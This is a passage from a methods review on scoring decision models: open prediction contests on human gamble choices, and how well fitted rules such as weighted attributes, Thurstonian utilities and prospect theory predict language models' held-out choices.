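The choice of method also changes which model is assigned to real people. Cueva reanalysed the 179 participants in Zurich individually, using their answers on both gains and losses. Cross-validation assigned 78 of them to a four-parameter prospect theory, while description length assigned 15 to it and 86 to the version with only γ.

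Compression requires a probability for every possible dataset, and when the amount of noise is a free parameter, complexity is infinite unless the researcher sets a minimum noise level. The fit term grows in proportion to the number of choices, while complexity grows only with the logarithm of that number. Researchers can cheaply collect thousands of answers from a language model, so the complexity penalty soon becomes negligible relative to fit, and compression favours a very flexible model that fits even slightly better per choice. Restrictiveness is the more useful warning in that case, because a model's restrictiveness score doesn't change when a researcher collects more replies to the same problems.

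### What should be eligible when the agent is an AI?

Fudenberg and colleagues choose the eligible set according to what is already known about the model. Prospect theory implies monotonicity, so they consider only monotone behaviour and measure what the theory rules out beyond that. But if an AI agent might sometimes prefer the worse of two gambles, monotonicity is a prediction that could fail. A researcher who excludes non-monotone behaviour then gives the theory no credit for predicting monotonicity correctly.

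The evidence on language models is mixed. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between assets described by their expected return and standard deviation. The models almost always rejected assets that were clearly worse, and they ranked assets consistently. But their choices also depended on irrelevant features. Moving an asset to another position could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly inferior third asset could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two.

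*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports less orderly behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If its choices came from one fixed score per item plus independent noise of the same kind for every item, it would choose A over C at least 70% of the time. Language models violated this condition more often than chance would explain in every combination of model and dataset. One dataset, Moral Machine, contains dilemmas about whose lives to save.

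The two findings are compatible. An agent that chooses A over C 65% of the time violates the condition but still ranks the three items in a consistent order. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since two numbers are easier to compare than two groups of people. It seems reasonable to assume near-monotone behaviour when language models choose between simply described assets, but not a single ranking when they compare complicated outcomes.

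The choice of which patterns are eligible can determine the whole result. If only patterns without cycles are eligible, the ranking model fits all of them and its restrictiveness is 0, compared with 0.26 if all patterns are eligible. A utility ranking's good fit is therefore evidence only to the extent that the agent might have chosen inconsistently.

In other cases, the choice hardly affects the score. When Fudenberg and colleagues dropped the monotonicity requirement, prospect theory's restrictiveness rose only from 0.28 to 0.29. The score changed so little partly because it divides prospect theory's average error by that of the baseline, expected value. Prospect theory's error rose from 63.75 to 102.41, but expected value's error rose by almost the same proportion. An agent that violated monotonicity could therefore be much harder for prospect theory to fit, even though the restrictiveness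 score barely changes. Reporting the undivided errors as well would show this.

Making every conceivable behaviour eligible is also a risky default. Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, study the case where the made-up behaviour is generated by coin flips. Restrictiveness is then closely tied to Rademacher complexity, a standard machine-learning measure of how well a family of rules can match random labels. In the ranking example, the two add up to 1 (0.26 and 0.74). As the number of different problems grows, no testable model can keep fitting the coin flips, so the restrictiveness of all such models approaches 1. The measure then no longer distinguishes expected utility from a more flexible theory that contains it. Ellis and Neff conclude that the eligible set should consist of economically meaningful behaviour, including some that the flexible theory can fit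 and the stricter one cannot.

For a language model, such a set could include ignoring the probabilities, always avoiding the option with the worst possible outcome, and always picking the option listed first. A researcher could also use the recorded choices of other language models.

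## What have open prediction contests shown about rival decision models?

A researcher who compares decision models often has a favourite, and usually picks both the models and the data. Open contests remove much of that freedom. The organisers publish some choices, anyone may submit a model, and the models are ranked by how well they predict choices that no entrant has seen. In the best-known contests on gambles, people made the choices, and AI was used only to predict them.

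### Sixty published problems and sixty sealed ones

Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth ran the contest that Erev and colleagues described in 2010. Each problem offered a choice between a sure payoff and a gamble between a higher and a lower one. A program drew the numbers at random so that about a third of the problems had a rare high payoff and another third a rare low one. In April 2008 the organisers published 60 problems with students' choices. In May they had new students answer 60 new problems, but did not look at the results until after the September deadline for entries.

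Fourteen teams submitted 23 models. Each was a computer program with fixed parameters that took the payoffs and probabilities as input and predicted the share of people who would gamble. The design follows a mild form of the generalisation criterion, since the new problems came from the same distribution as the old ones.

There were three separate competitions, which differed in how people learned about the options. In the description condition, people read the payoffs and probabilities and chose once. In the sampling condition, they got no description but could draw outcomes from both options as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. In the repeated condition, they pressed one of two unmarked buttons 100 times and saw what they had earned after each press. Twenty people answered each problem in each condition.

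### The equivalent number of observations

The winner was the model with the smallest average squared gap between the predicted and observed shares of people who gambled. This error is hard to interpret by itself. Even a perfect model would have missed the observed shares a little, because 20 people are a small sample. The organisers therefore converted it into an equivalent number of observations, or ENO, which is the number of people somebody would have to ask to predict a new problem as accurately as the model does:

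ENO = S² / (M − S²)

M is the average squared gap between the prediction and each person's choice, coded as 1 for the gamble and 0 for the sure payoff. S² is the variance of people's choices within a problem. M minus S² is the model's squared error in predicting the true share of people who choose the gamble. Estimating that share from the choices of k people gives an expected squared error of S²/k. The ENO is the k at which the two errors are equal.

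When n people answer each problem, M − S² equals the squared error on the observed shares minus S²/n. The most accurate model in the description condition had a squared error of 0.0102, and S² was 0.1636. With 20 people per problem, chance differences among them account for 0.1636 / 20 ≈ 0.0082 of the error, which leaves about 0.0020. The ENO is 0.1636 divided by 0.0020, or about 81. A researcher would have to ask more than 81 people about a new problem to predict it better than this model.

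Always predicting 50% gives an error of about 0.095 on these problems, and the irreducible error is 0.0082. The model's error was 0.0102, so it was (0.095 − 0.0102) / (0.095 − 0.0082), or about 98%, complete.

### Who won in 2008

| Condition | Winning entry | ENO | Organisers' best baseline | ENO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Logistic regression on payoffs and probabilities | 56 | Prospect theory with choice probabilities | 81 |
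| Sampling | Average of four different rules | 26 | Comparison of small samples | 15 |
| Repeated choice | A model based on ACT-R, a general theory of memory | 32.5 | Small samples of past payoffs, including the latest | 47 |

The organisers had published baseline models, partly to discourage weak entries. The winning entry beat the best baseline only in the sampling condition. (The regression's published error of 0.0126 gives an ENO of 37 by the formula, not 56, but the regression comes second to the baseline either way.) Erev and colleagues admit that a pessimist could conclude that contests aren't a very effective way to produce useful models. They prefer to think that the baselines were hard to beat because these were small changes to models that had already predicted well in earlier research.

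The description condition also showed how much choice probabilities matter. A version of prospect theory that doesn't predict them got the majority choice right in 93% of the sealed problems, nearly as often as the version that does (95%). But its ENO was only 2.2, because it predicted in every problem that everybody would choose the same option. The organisers also paid 32 Harvard students to predict the results after playing the problems themselves. The students' intuition did no better, with a median ENO of 1.88, about the same as always predicting 50% (1.89).

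None of the models built for described gambles worked in the other two conditions. The prospect-theory baseline had an ENO of 2.3 in the sampling condition, lower than the 5.4 for always predicting 50%. People behaved as if they gave rare payoffs too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learned about them by experience. Prospect theory was 98% complete on described gambles, so a researcher who had tested it only on those would have had no sign that it would fail elsewhere.

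### BEAST and the 2015 contest

The next big contest on gambles required entrants to submit one model that could handle both description and experience. Harman, Yu and colleagues (2021), who entered the contest, describe and criticise its rules in *How to Use a Multicriteria Comparison Procedure to Improve Modeling Competitions*. Each participant read a description of two options and chose between them 25 times, with no feedback in the first five rounds and full feedback after that. The organisers published choices on 90 problems and withheld 60 more. Thirty of the published problems were included to reproduce 14 known anomalies, patterns of choice that contradict standard economic theory. A model had to reproduce all 14 to compete.

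Of the 53 groups that registered, 25 submitted a model. The organisers' baseline was called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), and all the top entries were minor variants of it. Machine-learning entries fitted the published choices almost perfectly but did worst on the sealed ones, a sign of overfitting with only 90 problems to learn from. Three versions of prospect theory finished in the middle. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) reports that the best of them had 1.87 times BEAST's error.

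BEAST explains choices very differently from prospect theory. It has no curved utility function and no probability weights. Instead, it assumes that people don't fully trust the description and fall back on strategies that served them well in situations that seemed similar. In its form for simple described gambles, a simulated person chooses option A if

(EV_A − EV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

EV is the expected value, e is random noise, and ST is the average payoff in a few imagined draws from the option. For each draw, the simulated person applies one of four sampling tools to both options:

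- The unbiased tool draws a payoff with the stated probabilities.
- The uniform tool treats all the listed payoffs as equally likely.
- The pessimistic tool takes the worst payoff, if the two options' worst payoffs meet certain conditions.
- The sign tool registers only whether the payoff is a gain, a loss or zero.

In the model's draws, a good outcome for one option tends to come with a good outcome for the other. Its predictions therefore depend on regret, the gap between what an option paid and what the other would have paid. In prospect theory, by contrast, the value of each option doesn't depend on the alternative.

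Suppose a simulated person chooses between a sure 5 and a 1% chance of 500, which have the same expected value. The person makes only one draw, the noise is tiny, and the pessimistic tool's conditions hold. With the unbiased tool, the person gambles 1% of the time. With the uniform tool, the person gambles 50% of the time, because 500 and zero are equally likely to be drawn. With the pessimistic tool, the person always takes the sure 5. With the sign tool, the options tie if the draw is 500 and the person takes the sure 5 otherwise, so the person gambles about 0.5% of the time. If all four tools are equally common, the person gambles about 13% of the time. An observer might conclude that this person overweights small probabilities, although no step in the calculation transforms a probability.

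According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), the program predicts a group's choices by simulating 4,000 people. They differ in how noisy they are, how many draws they make and how much they use the biased tools. The program draws these traits at random from ranges that start at zero or one, and fitting the model means finding the upper ends of the ranges. The organisers did this by trying many combinations, because this kind of simulation has no simple formula for the likelihood.

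### Adding machine learning in 2018

BEAST-GB, a machine learning model that builds on BEAST, won the 2018 contest. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a hybrid of theory and data. GB stands for gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. BEAST-GB gives the trees BEAST's prediction as one of their inputs, so they only have to learn where the theory goes wrong. This is much easier than learning about choice from scratch, for which the contest still offered too few problems. Nobody entered a version of prospect theory this time. The organisers fitted one themselves to the described gambles without feedback, and its error was about twice BEAST's.

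The winners tried another way of combining the two in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate BEAST on many artificial problems, then adjusted it to fit the human choices from the contest. Its squared error on the contest's test problems was 0.0048, almost a third lower than the 0.0070 of the organisers' theoretical baseline. The network came after the contest, when the test problems were no longer secret, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence than a win would have been.

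In both cases, the theory made up for missing data, so a flexible predictor with enough data would presumably not need it.

### Thirteen thousand problems

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices on about 13,000 problems online and trained neural networks on the resulting dataset, choices13k. Some networks had to follow the form of a classical theory, for example by multiplying a learned utility by a learned probability weight, while others could let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble. With this much data, the networks that allowed this dependence predicted better. The result agrees with BEAST that people do not judge each gamble in isolation.

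But a network trained on one dataset also learns the peculiarities of that dataset. The 2024 work on dataset bias compared models across several datasets, including on problems where one gamble was clearly better because it gave at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff. In choices13k, people's choices in these problems were consistently closer to 50-50 than models trained on laboratory data predicted. One possible reason is that online participants answered more carelessly. If people who pay attention take the better gamble 95% of the time and a fifth of the participants click at random, the observed share falls to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 86%. A network trained on such data will correctly predict 86% for that website's participants, but the same prediction would be too low for more attentive participants in a laboratory.

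To test this explanation, the researchers took a network trained on laboratory choices and added a component for decision noise. It then predicted choices13k better than any other model that had not been trained on that dataset. So part of the apparent discovery about how people evaluate gambles was probably due to how noisily this group answered. The problem especially affects BEAST because it removes the noise term when one option is clearly better.

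This affects completeness scores. When a neural network trained on a dataset serves as the ceiling, every regularity in the dataset that a theory misses lowers its score, including patterns caused by careless clicking. A researcher can check for this by adding a simple noise parameter to the theory or by also measuring the ceiling on a second dataset.

The theory also remains useful when a large dataset is available. Plonsky and colleagues report that BEAST-GB predicted choices in two large datasets better than both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted well in experimental settings it had not been trained on.

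### Why did a comparison of 58 models favour prospect theory?

In 2022 He, Analytis and Bhatia published a comparison of 58 models on 19 datasets of people's choices, and a version of cumulative prospect theory came first. This was also a test on held-out choices, so overfitting alone can't explain the disagreement with the contests. Agassi and Plonsky went back to the data to find out what does. They point to four differences:

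| | Comparison of 58 models | Contests of 2015 and 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part | Only those with a likelihood formula, so BEAST was left out | Any program |
| Kinds of problem | Described gambles with up to two payoffs | Also more payoffs, unknown odds and feedback |
| Choice of problems | Mostly designed by hand | Mostly drawn at random |
| Whose choices the models predicted | People whose other choices were in the training data | New people |

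Four of the 19 datasets had to be dropped before BEAST was added. Three had mislabelled problems. In the fourth, people had answered many of the problems twice, so the same problem could end up in both the training and test data.

On the remaining 15 datasets, prospect theory still ranked first. BEAST did reasonably well on gambles that mixed gains and losses but poorly on those with gains only. Agassi and Plonsky then built a more adaptable version, AdaBEAST, which lets each sampling tool have its own frequency and drops the expected-value term. It ranked fifth on mixed gambles and tenth on gains-only gambles.

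The ranking changed when Agassi and Plonsky predicted each person's choices by averaging a model's predictions for everyone else in the experiment. BEAST and AdaBEAST now both ranked in the top three on mixed gambles and did not differ significantly from prospect theory. On gains, the best model was salience theory, in which people focus on the payoffs that stand out most, but AdaBEAST was not significantly worse.

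Prospect theory's flexibility is a plausible explanation. With several parameters fitted to each person, it can capture that person's habits within one experiment, which helps only when predicting the same person's choices. Hand-designed problems probably add to the advantage. BEAST did worst on datasets for which researchers had chosen problems specifically to show that the selection of problems can shift people's choices.

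AdaBEAST beat all 58 models in the only two datasets that consisted entirely of randomly drawn problems. This result warrants some caution because AdaBEAST was made for this comparison, two datasets are a small sample, and one of them came from the 2015 contest paper that introduced BEAST.

Which ranking is more relevant depends on the purpose. A company that has thousands of past choices by one language model and wants to predict the next faces the same kind of task as in the 58-model comparison, and a flexible model fitted to that agent may work best. Someone who wants to predict the choices of a language model they have never tested is in a position closer to that of a contest entrant.

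### Does a single score narrow the field?

Harman and colleagues object that a contest with one winner and one score attracts too little variety. In 2015, 15 of the 25 entries were variations of BEAST, which Harman and colleagues blame on the rules. Entrants already had BEAST, which met the difficult entry condition of reproducing all 14 anomalies. Only squared error counted after that, so the obvious way to win was to improve BEAST slightly. At least two groups gave up because their models couldn't meet the condition. It may also have been unfair, since one of the 14 anomalies, the reflection effect, did not show up in the contest's own data, although the organisers list it among the effects they reproduced. When most entries share the same assumptions, the results provide little evidence about other assumptions.

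Harman and colleagues propose scoring models on nine criteria in three groups. The theoretical criteria are whether people can use the model to make intuitive predictions and whether it applies to many kinds of task. The psychological criteria are whether it assumes only knowledge and mental abilities that people have, and whether its mental steps are identifiable. The scientific criteria are simplicity, accurate predictions of new choices, the ability to reproduce known effects, and whether the model could turn out to be wrong. Reproducing the anomalies would then count toward a model's score instead of determining whether it may enter. Each criterion would produce a ranking, and a method from voting theory would combine the rankings. They expect accuracy to remain the most influential criterion in most cases, because it ranks every model, while judges would score many of the others only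 as yes or no.

The criticism of the contest rules is more convincing than the proposal to use panels of judges. The rules did leave some room for other ideas, though. One of the critics' own two entries in 2015 used BEAST for the rounds without feedback and a memory model for the rest, and it finished second, statistically level with the winner. Panels of judges would bring back the personal opinions that a contest is supposed to keep out, but some of the criteria can be measured objectively. For example, organisers could report each model's restrictiveness next to its error to show whether the model could have failed.

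Another proposal also uses judges, but gives them a task whose answers can be checked. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations and the Potential Benefit of Prediction Competitions*, suggest that entrants also submit a one-page description of their model. Judges would use it to predict what the model predicts for new problems. A model would score well if the judges could anticipate its predictions and those predictions were accurate. They concede that the contests have had little effect on the field so far, pointing to the continued rise in citations of the original prospect theory papers. They favor the explanation that researchers who have learned to work with one family of models gain little in the short run from switching to another.

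### What a contest on AI agents' choices must fix

A similar contest could use a language model as the agent, with entrants predicting how often it takes each gamble. Organisers could copy much of the 2008 design, but they would need rules for several things that were harmless when the participants were students.

The agent has to stay the same between the two rounds of a contest. In 2008 it was enough to draw both groups of students from the same university. The developer of a hosted language model, however, may update or withdraw it between rounds. A model with downloadable weights is the safest choice, because the organisers can name the exact file. With a hosted model, they should collect both sets of choices within a few days and repeat some control problems at the beginning and end. If the choice rates on those problems shift by more than chance would explain, the agent has probably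 changed.

Keeping the test problems secret is also harder. Anybody can put a million extra gambles to a language model, whereas an entrant in 2008 could not easily recruit another thousand students. If the organisers publish the procedure that draws the problems, as the 2010 paper does in full, the entrant with the largest budget can train a flexible predictor on almost every kind of problem in the test. The organisers could reduce this advantage by publishing a very large set of choices. They should draw the test problems only after the deadline, so that nobody can look up the agent's answers in advance. Entries must also run without an internet connection and within a size limit. Otherwise the best entry would be a second copy of the agent, which can come close to the highest achievable accuracy without offering any rule.

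The rules need to state every setting that affects the replies, including the temperature, the amount of reasoning allowed, the full prompt with any system instructions, the order of the options, the number of repeats, and the program that turns replies into choices. If wording and order vary in the test, they should vary in the same way in the published data. The organisers also have to decide whether entries may use the wording and order as inputs, since this changes how well any entry can predict.

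Repeated replies from the agent can replace the 20 students, and the ENO is then the number of calls to the agent that would predict its behavior as accurately as the model does. If an agent gambles 90% of the time on every problem and a model predicts 85%, S² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the ENO is 0.09 / 0.0025 = 36. If the agent gambles 99% of the time and the model predicts 94%, the squared error is the same but the ENO is only about 4, because a few calls are enough to learn what the agent does. If the agent never varies, one call gives the exact answer and any imperfect model has an ENO of zero. Squared error and completeness are therefore better main scores for very consistent agents.

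Once a contest's problems and the agent's choices are online, developers may include them in the training text of later models. A later agent might then repeat published answers, and a language model used as a predictor might reproduce them too. The problems from the 2008 contest are already unsuitable because the paper prints all 120 with the share of people who gambled. Organisers should draw new problems for each round and keep some of the old ones private. They can then give a later agent both published and private problems from the same distribution. If a rule predicts the agent's choices well on the private problems but fails on the published ones, the agent may be repeating memorised answers.

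## How well do compact rules predict language models' held-out choices?

Nobody has yet run such a contest, so the evidence on language models comes from separate studies, most of which had other aims. They differ in which choices they held out, and some held out none. Freedman and Toni's study of drug choices, used earlier to illustrate a weighted sum of attributes, is the most thorough test so far.

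### Four weights and 100 new problems

Freedman and Toni generated 400 problems for fitting and 100 for testing. Each problem offered two options rated low, medium or high on four attributes, with each option better than the other on at least one. The same problems appeared in three themes, as choices between drugs, public policies or pieces of software. The agents were four fairly small language models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. Each ran at two levels of reasoning before answering, which makes eight combinations of model and reasoning level, or 24 across the three themes.

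Every problem came in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and the order of the two options. The agent answered each version three times, so each combination has 4,800 replies for fitting and 1,200 for testing. Freedman and Toni fitted a separate logistic rule to each combination, with one weight per attribute and a constant to capture any general preference for option A.

The data were split by problem, so all 12 replies to a problem are in the same set, and no test problem appears reworded in the training set. The test is still a little easier than it sounds, because the rule uses only how many levels apart the options are on each attribute, and different problems can share these differences. If we ignore which option is called A, only 232 possible sets of differences involve a trade-off. If the levels were uniformly random, about five in six test problems would share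 their differences with a training problem.

The fitted rules predicted 80.4% of the test replies. Two rules without fitted parameters did worse. One counts the attributes on which each option is better, and the other adds up the levels with equal weights.

| Theme | Count of better attributes | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 62.4% | 70.3% | 77.9% |
| Policy | 63.8% | 68.6% | 83.2% |
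| Software | 63.9% | 68.7% | 80.0% |
| All three | 63.4% | 69.2% | 80.4% |

Fitting the weights thus raises accuracy by 11 percentage points over equal weighting and by 17 over counting. Much of the 11-point gain could come from breaking ties. With uniformly random levels, the equal-weight rule would rate both options the same in about a quarter of problems. Freedman and Toni count a tie as a prediction of option A, which is right about half the time because they showed each option equally often under each label. Even slightly unequal weights break most of these ties.

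Predictability also varied widely between agents. GPT-5-mini's policy choices were the easiest to predict, at 89.0% in the setting with more reasoning. The reasoning version of Ministral was the hardest to predict in every theme, at 65% to 66%. Its replies may be noisier, or it may follow a rule that a weighted sum cannot express.

### How complete is the rule?

Freedman and Toni also fitted two more flexible predictors to the same choices. The first gives one-level and two-level differences separate weights, so going from low to high need not count twice as much as going from low to medium. The second is a lookup table with one entry for each set of differences, which relies on the first predictor's estimate where data is scarce. On the test replies, the original rule scored 80.39%, the version with separate weights 80.45% and the table 80.56%.

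If the table's score were the ceiling, the rule would be 0.3039 / 0.3056, or 99%, complete. This figure is an upper bound because the table averages fewer than two training problems per entry and could easily miss regularities. The table also relies so heavily on an additive rule that it is unlikely to capture non-additive effects, such as an agent ignoring efficacy whenever safety is low.

The agreement bound gives a limit on the other side. Two replies to the same problem picked the same option 73.3% of the time, averaged over all pairs among the 12 replies. The ceiling is therefore at most

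1/2 + (1/2)√(2 × 0.733 − 1) ≈ 84.1%

and completeness is at least (0.804 − 0.5) / (0.841 − 0.5), or about 89%. Taken together, the two estimates put completeness between 89% and 99%.

This lower limit is approximate, because the two figures may not cover the same conditions. The 80.4% covers all three main themes and all eight settings, but Freedman and Toni do not list the conditions behind their pooled agreement figure. The agreement figure also has a wide 95% interval, from 68.5% to 77.7%. The rule would be at least 100% complete at the low end of that interval and at least 82% complete at the high end.

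A second experiment avoids the mismatch because Freedman and Toni report agreement and accuracy for the same agent on the same test problems. Two of the language models chose between cybersecurity plans for a hospital, each rated on six attributes. The researchers again used 400 problems for fitting and 100 for testing.

| Agent and task | Agreement | Ceiling at most | Rule's accuracy | Completeness at least |
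|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight settings, three themes | 73.3% | 84.1% | 80.4% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini, hospital plans | 82.2% | 90.1% | 84.7% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B, hospital plans | 86.1% | 92.5% | 89.0% | 92% |

The results are close to the pooled estimate, which makes it more credible.

All three estimates treat the order of the prompt as noise, because the 12 replies come from four versions of each problem. A predictor that used the order might exceed 84%, which would make the rule less complete by comparison. The rule's constant for option A already uses a little of this information, so the rule's score does not reflect the four attributes alone. The agreement figure is also slightly biased, because only 12 of the 66 pairs among 12 replies (18%) come from the same version, whereas two independent replies would share a version 25% of the time. Even if exact repeats always agreed, correcting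 for this would only lower the pooled estimate from 89% to 85%.

The choice of naive benchmark matters more. Random guessing is easy to beat because every attribute is desirable, so anyone would expect an agent to favour higher levels. If the equal-weight rule is the naive benchmark instead, completeness is at least (80.4 − 69.2) / (84.1 − 69.2), or 75%. The compact rule therefore still captures most of what can be learned about how a particular agent weighs the attributes.

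### The rule against the agent's own explanation

Each reply also named the attribute that mattered most for the choice, as in "A. Safety." Freedman and Toni compared this with the fitted driver, the attribute whose weight times the difference between the options most favors the option the rule predicts. The two matched 61.0% of the time. When the language model was asked in a separate conversation to score how decisive each attribute was, the match rate was about the same, at 61.3%.

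Some mismatches between stated and fitted drivers occur when two attributes contribute almost equally to the choice. For Qwen3-14B choosing policies, effectiveness had about 40% of the total weight and compliance about 22%. If one policy is one level better on effectiveness and two levels better on compliance, compliance is the fitted driver by a small margin, and an agent that names effectiveness is hardly wrong. Stated and fitted drivers differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, and 11% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

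Freedman and Toni changed the prompts in 314 test cases where the fitted driver differed from the stated one, to find out which had more influence on the choice. Removing the fitted driver from the prompt changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the stated driver changed it in 36.0%. When they kept the attribute but set it to medium for both options, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%. Because replies vary, some choices would have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

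These cases come from only three combinations of agent and theme, but they test the rule further because none of the problems used to fit it had a missing attribute. On this evidence, the weights are a better guide than the explanation to what would change the agent's choice.

### Utility rankings

A rule with attribute weights can value a drug that the agent has never been asked about. Another common method gives every outcome its own number. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between outcomes described in a sentence, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome is a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The agent chooses the outcome with the higher draw, so

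P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as the logistic function. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the agent picks x about 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 1, it does so about 76% of the time.

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of outcomes, so asking about all of them soon takes a lot of compute. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a procedure that chooses which pairs to ask about, which gave more accurate utilities than asking about the same number of random pairs.

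They treat the quality of the fit as a measure of how coherent an agent's preferences are. By this measure, current language models are highly coherent, and *Utility Engineering* reports that coherence emerges with scale. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applied the method to 144 education scenarios, quotes the finding that the accuracy of the fitted utilities rises steadily as language models get larger.

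Accuracy can rise, however, either because the choices fit a ranking better or because the replies vary less. Suppose two replies to the same question agree 60% of the time for a small language model and 90% for a large one. The ceilings on accuracy are then at most 72% and 95%. If the fitted utilities predict 70% of the small model's choices and 92% of the large one's, the ranking is at least 89% complete for the first and 94% for the second. Accuracy is 22 percentage points higher for the large model, almost entirely because its replies vary less. Reporting agreement between repeated replies alongside accuracy would show how much each cause contributes.

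The study of education scenarios presented each of the 10,296 pairs ten times and fitted the utilities to all of them, so its measure of coherence is an in-sample fit. The model has two parameters per scenario, nearly 290 in total, which makes it compact relative to the number of pairs but not to the number of scenarios.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested the same kind of ranking on held-out choices. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of these choices on average across seven language models and four kinds of outcome. Guessing would get 50% and no predictor can exceed 100%, so the ranking is at least 0.444 / 0.5, or 89%, complete relative to guessing.

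This test used new pairs, but both outcomes in each pair had already appeared in other pairs. Suppose an agent chooses a parrot over a goldfish and a goldfish over a cactus. Predicting that it will choose the parrot over the cactus only requires that its choices are consistent. The prediction can fail, since the agent might prefer the cactus, or its choices might be too erratic for any ranking to help. Passing the test shows that a single ranking describes the choices between these outcomes, but not why one outcome ranks above another.

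A consistent agent's held-out choices are very easy to predict when there are many outcomes. If an agent always follows a strict ranking of n outcomes and the researcher holds out one pair, the other choices determine the held-out choice unless the two outcomes are neighbours in the ranking. In that case, the researcher has to guess. Neighbours make up 2/n of all pairs, so the expected accuracy is 1 − 1/n, which is 80% with five outcomes and over 99% with 144. A useful baseline would be to predict that the agent chooses whichever outcome won more of its other comparisons, which requires no fitting.

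A ranking cannot predict choices involving an outcome that was not in the data, because it has no number for that outcome. To test predictions about new outcomes, a researcher would have to hold out every pair that contains certain outcomes. Holding out 14 of the 144 education scenarios would put 1,911 pairs in the test set, and the ranking's predictions for all of them would be guesses, because each pair would include at least one new scenario. A rule that calculates utility from features, such as the amount of money or the number of people affected, could make testable predictions about these pairs.

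### Prospect theory on held-out choices

Ge and colleagues scored their four-parameter version of prospect theory on choices not used for fitting. They presented the gambles either with the odds stated or as a list of payoffs from 20 or 100 past draws. The table gives the correlation between predicted and observed choice rates, with the squared error in brackets. The first three agents are reasoning models and the other four are conversational models.

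| Agent | Stated odds | Past payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.00 (0.001) | 0.98 (0.010) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 (0.007) | 0.98 (0.009) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 (0.014) | 0.94 (0.025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 (0.015) | 0.58 (0.047) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.77 (0.040) | 0.45 (0.048) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 (0.053) | 0.55 (0.078) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 (0.050) | 0.58 (0.106) |

The reasoning models' choices look almost perfectly predictable, but this is weak evidence for prospect theory. Their choices also correlated at 0.86 to 1.00 with those of a hypothetical agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value, a rule with no parameters to fit. Prospect theory includes that rule as a special case, so it was bound to predict these choices well.

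The test also covers a narrow range of gambles. All of them come from three base pairs, which Ge and colleagues varied by changing the order, turning gains into losses, asking for different kinds of explanation, or replacing the odds with past payoffs. A good score on any split of the data is therefore better evidence that a rule predicts choices for new presentations than for new payoffs and odds.

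Even without a flexible predictor, the size of the errors shows that the rule misses something about the conversational models' choices. Each observed choice rate comes from about ten replies, so chance variation adds at most 0.25 / 10 = 0.025 to the squared error, and less if the agent has a clear preference. The errors for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 with stated odds are about twice that maximum, and GPT-4.1's error with past payoffs is four times as large as the maximum. So at least half of the error in those cases is systematic, and a better predictor with access to the whole prompt could remove it.

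The order of the options is a likely cause of the formula's prediction errors, because it affects conversational models' choices and the formula has no term for it. The formula also ignores whether the prompt asked for an explanation, which affected these models too. A researcher could add a constant for the first option, as Freedman and Toni did, before concluding that these agents don't weigh payoffs as prospect theory describes.

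Training in mathematical reasoning seems to make agents more predictable. With stated odds, the correlation was 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.00 for its mathematical version. But with past payoffs, the mathematical version's correlation was only 0.54, so an agent that is easy to predict in one format may not be in another.

Accurate predictions did not determine the parameter values either. Ge and colleagues also fitted the standard version of the theory, which keeps the loss-aversion parameter. It fitted about equally well, but for several reasoning models the loss-aversion estimate reached 1,000, the highest value allowed. These models' choices are close to expected value, so taking the estimate literally would greatly overstate their loss aversion.

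### A rule for imperfect choice

Abels and colleagues fitted a larger rule to choices in three games about shared resources. Its utility depends on the agent's own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality between them and the effect on the environment. Choices in such games also depend on what may happen in later rounds, so the rule has further parameters for how the agent gets from values to actions:

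- how much it discounts later consequences
- how often it looks only one step ahead
- how reliably it picks the action with the highest value
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action
- how often it acts regardless of value.

Fitting the utilities and these parameters together generally predicted held-out choices better than fixing some of the parameters or assuming that the agent plans optimally. The planning assumption also affects how choices are interpreted. An agent that takes too much from a common pool may care little about others, or it may fail to look ahead. Under a rule that assumes perfect planning, only the agent's preferences can explain the behavior.

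The comparison shows that the extra parameters are worth including, but it doesn't measure how much predictable variation remains, because all the competing predictors are restricted forms of the same rule.

### Fits without held-out choices

Marks and Vollberg fitted several rules to nine language models' choices between sure sums and gambles at even odds. The table shows the share of choices that three of these rules reproduced. The prospect-theory version has separate curves for gains and losses. All the figures are in-sample.

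| Agent | Expected value | Expected utility | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 82% | 88% | 95% |
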